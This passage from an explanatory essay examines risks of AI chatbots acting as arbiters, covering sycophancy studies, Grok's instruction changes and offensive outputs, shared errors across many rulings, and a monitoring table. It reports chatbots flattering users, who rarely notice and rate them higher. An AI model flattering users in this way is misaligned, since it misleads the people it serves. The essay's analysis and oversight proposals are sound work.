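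Participants were poor at noticing the flattery, and described the supportive and critical chatbots as objective or fair about equally often. In the experiment that varied the source, people who thought the adviser more objective were also more affected by its support. In the live chat, participants rated the supportive chatbot's answers about 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A company that chose between the two chatbots by asking its users would probably pick the one that left them more convinced they were right.

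The supportive chatbot also mentioned the other person less often, which might explain part of the effect. Before answering, the chatbot could simply ask the user what the other person would say, though these experiments didn't test that change.

### Losing practice at settling disputes

If machines settle people's disputes, people may get worse at settling them. In a small example that supports this worry, Gangji said that players in a British professional league gave each other generous calls and got on better when they called their own lines. Automated line calling is now reaching junior and college tennis, where players have often called their own lines.

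He may be describing unusually good-natured players, and many people have learned from such matches only that their opponents cheat. The umpire study is somewhat reassuring, since umpires who still made the first call didn't become noticeably less accurate, but it doesn't show what happens to officials who stop making calls. A system that lets people try to settle a dispute first, and rules only if they fail, would preserve some practice with little downside.

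### One owner and millions of users

The company that runs an automated judge can change its rulings for everyone at once, and xAI has already done this with its chatbot, Grok. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had altered Grok's instructions without permission. In July, after another change to its instructions, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and removed the change.

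That same month, Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Elon Musk, who controlled the company, called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day a new version named low birth rates instead, the New York Times reported. The example shows that Grok's owner could replace an answer he disliked within a day. It doesn't show that Grok became less accurate, because the question has no agreed right answer.

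Newspapers and television channels have owners too, but a newspaper's readers all see the same article, and can quote it and complain about it. Grok writes a new answer for each person, and hardly anyone else sees most of them, so a slight change in its answers could go unnoticed for a long time. A stronger reason not to worry about Grok's owner is that users can ask a different bot, which is easy for people arguing on X but not an option for a builder whose contract names one AI judge.

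xAI began publishing the instructions after the May incident, which helps, but they would not reveal a change made by retraining the model. Community Notes is easier to inspect because X publishes its code and data. X's rule against confirming true posts also affects millions of people, but outsiders could find the exact lines of code responsible and argue that X should change them.

### The same mistake everywhere

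Suppose 1,000 disputes turn on the same awkward clause, and any judge, whether human or machine, has a 5% chance of misreading it. If a different person decides each case independently, about 50 parties will wrongly lose. If one consistent machine decides them all, there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 cases will be decided wrongly and a 95% chance that none will. The average is 50 wrong rulings either way, but the machine makes a much larger number of errors more likely.

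A shared mistake can also be harder to recognise. When human judges disagree about a clause, lawyers notice that it is ambiguous. If a machine reads the clause the same way every time, its meaning looks settled. A second model may not expose the mistake, since different models often get the same questions wrong.

A mistake that an AI system repeats in 50 rulings is easier to correct than 50 unrelated mistakes, provided that the operator has kept records and can reopen old rulings. Once somebody proves that the system misread a clause, the operator can find everyone affected. Repeated mistakes are therefore most dangerous where rulings take effect immediately and nobody can undo them. People's mistakes aren't fully independent either, as tennis umpires' old tendency to call close balls out suggests.

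### Disputes that would otherwise get no ruling

Without the machine, often nobody would decide the dispute, although many of these comparisons assume that a competent person would. People asked Grok about 24,729 posts that had no Community Note. Most amateur tennis matches have never had line judges, and many people with a good claim for a few hundred pounds never bring it because a hearing would cost too much.

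This is probably the best argument for tolerating some of the harms above. It compares the machine with leaving the parties to themselves, rather than with a judge. That standard is lower, but a machine can still fail it. Someone reading a true headline may be worse off if a chatbot wrongly tells them it is false than if they hear nothing about it, and two flatmates might have made up by morning if neither had asked who was right. An operator who relies on this argument should also check that nobody was ruling on these disputes before, because an organisation may use a cheap machine to replace people who were already doing the job.

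### What to monitor

The tennis researchers could study umpires only because Hawk-Eye had recorded balls before players could challenge calls. An operator should likewise start measuring before it launches its system, since it can't reconstruct most of these figures later.

| Effect | What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' decisions | First decisions before any correction, with each kind of error counted separately | One kind of error rises while the total stays the same |
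| Supply of officials | New trainees, days worked, ages, and how many could take over if the system failed | Too few to cover a day without the machine |
| Parties' tactics | When each party noticed a problem and when it objected | Objections cluster after a party has lost |
| Public argument | Askers' beliefs before the verdict, just after it and a month later, including on true claims | People accept only the verdicts that favour their side |
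| Private quarrels | Whether people later spoke or apologised, compared with a randomly chosen group that got no verdict | Quarrels last longer among people who got one |
| Owner's changes | Rulings on a fixed set of old cases, rerun every day | More rulings change than ordinary variation explains |
| Shared mistakes | The cause of each confirmed error | One cause accounts for a large share |

The daily rerun costs little and doesn't require the owner's cooperation, so a trade association or newspaper could do it. Suppose the group uses 200 cases, and 4% of the rulings normally differ from the usual answer. It should expect about eight differences a day, and more than 16 would be very unusual. It should also check who benefits, because eight changes that all favour landlords are more worrying than twelve that favour landlords and tenants equally. The group should keep the cases private, or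 the owner could make sure that the rulings on them never change.
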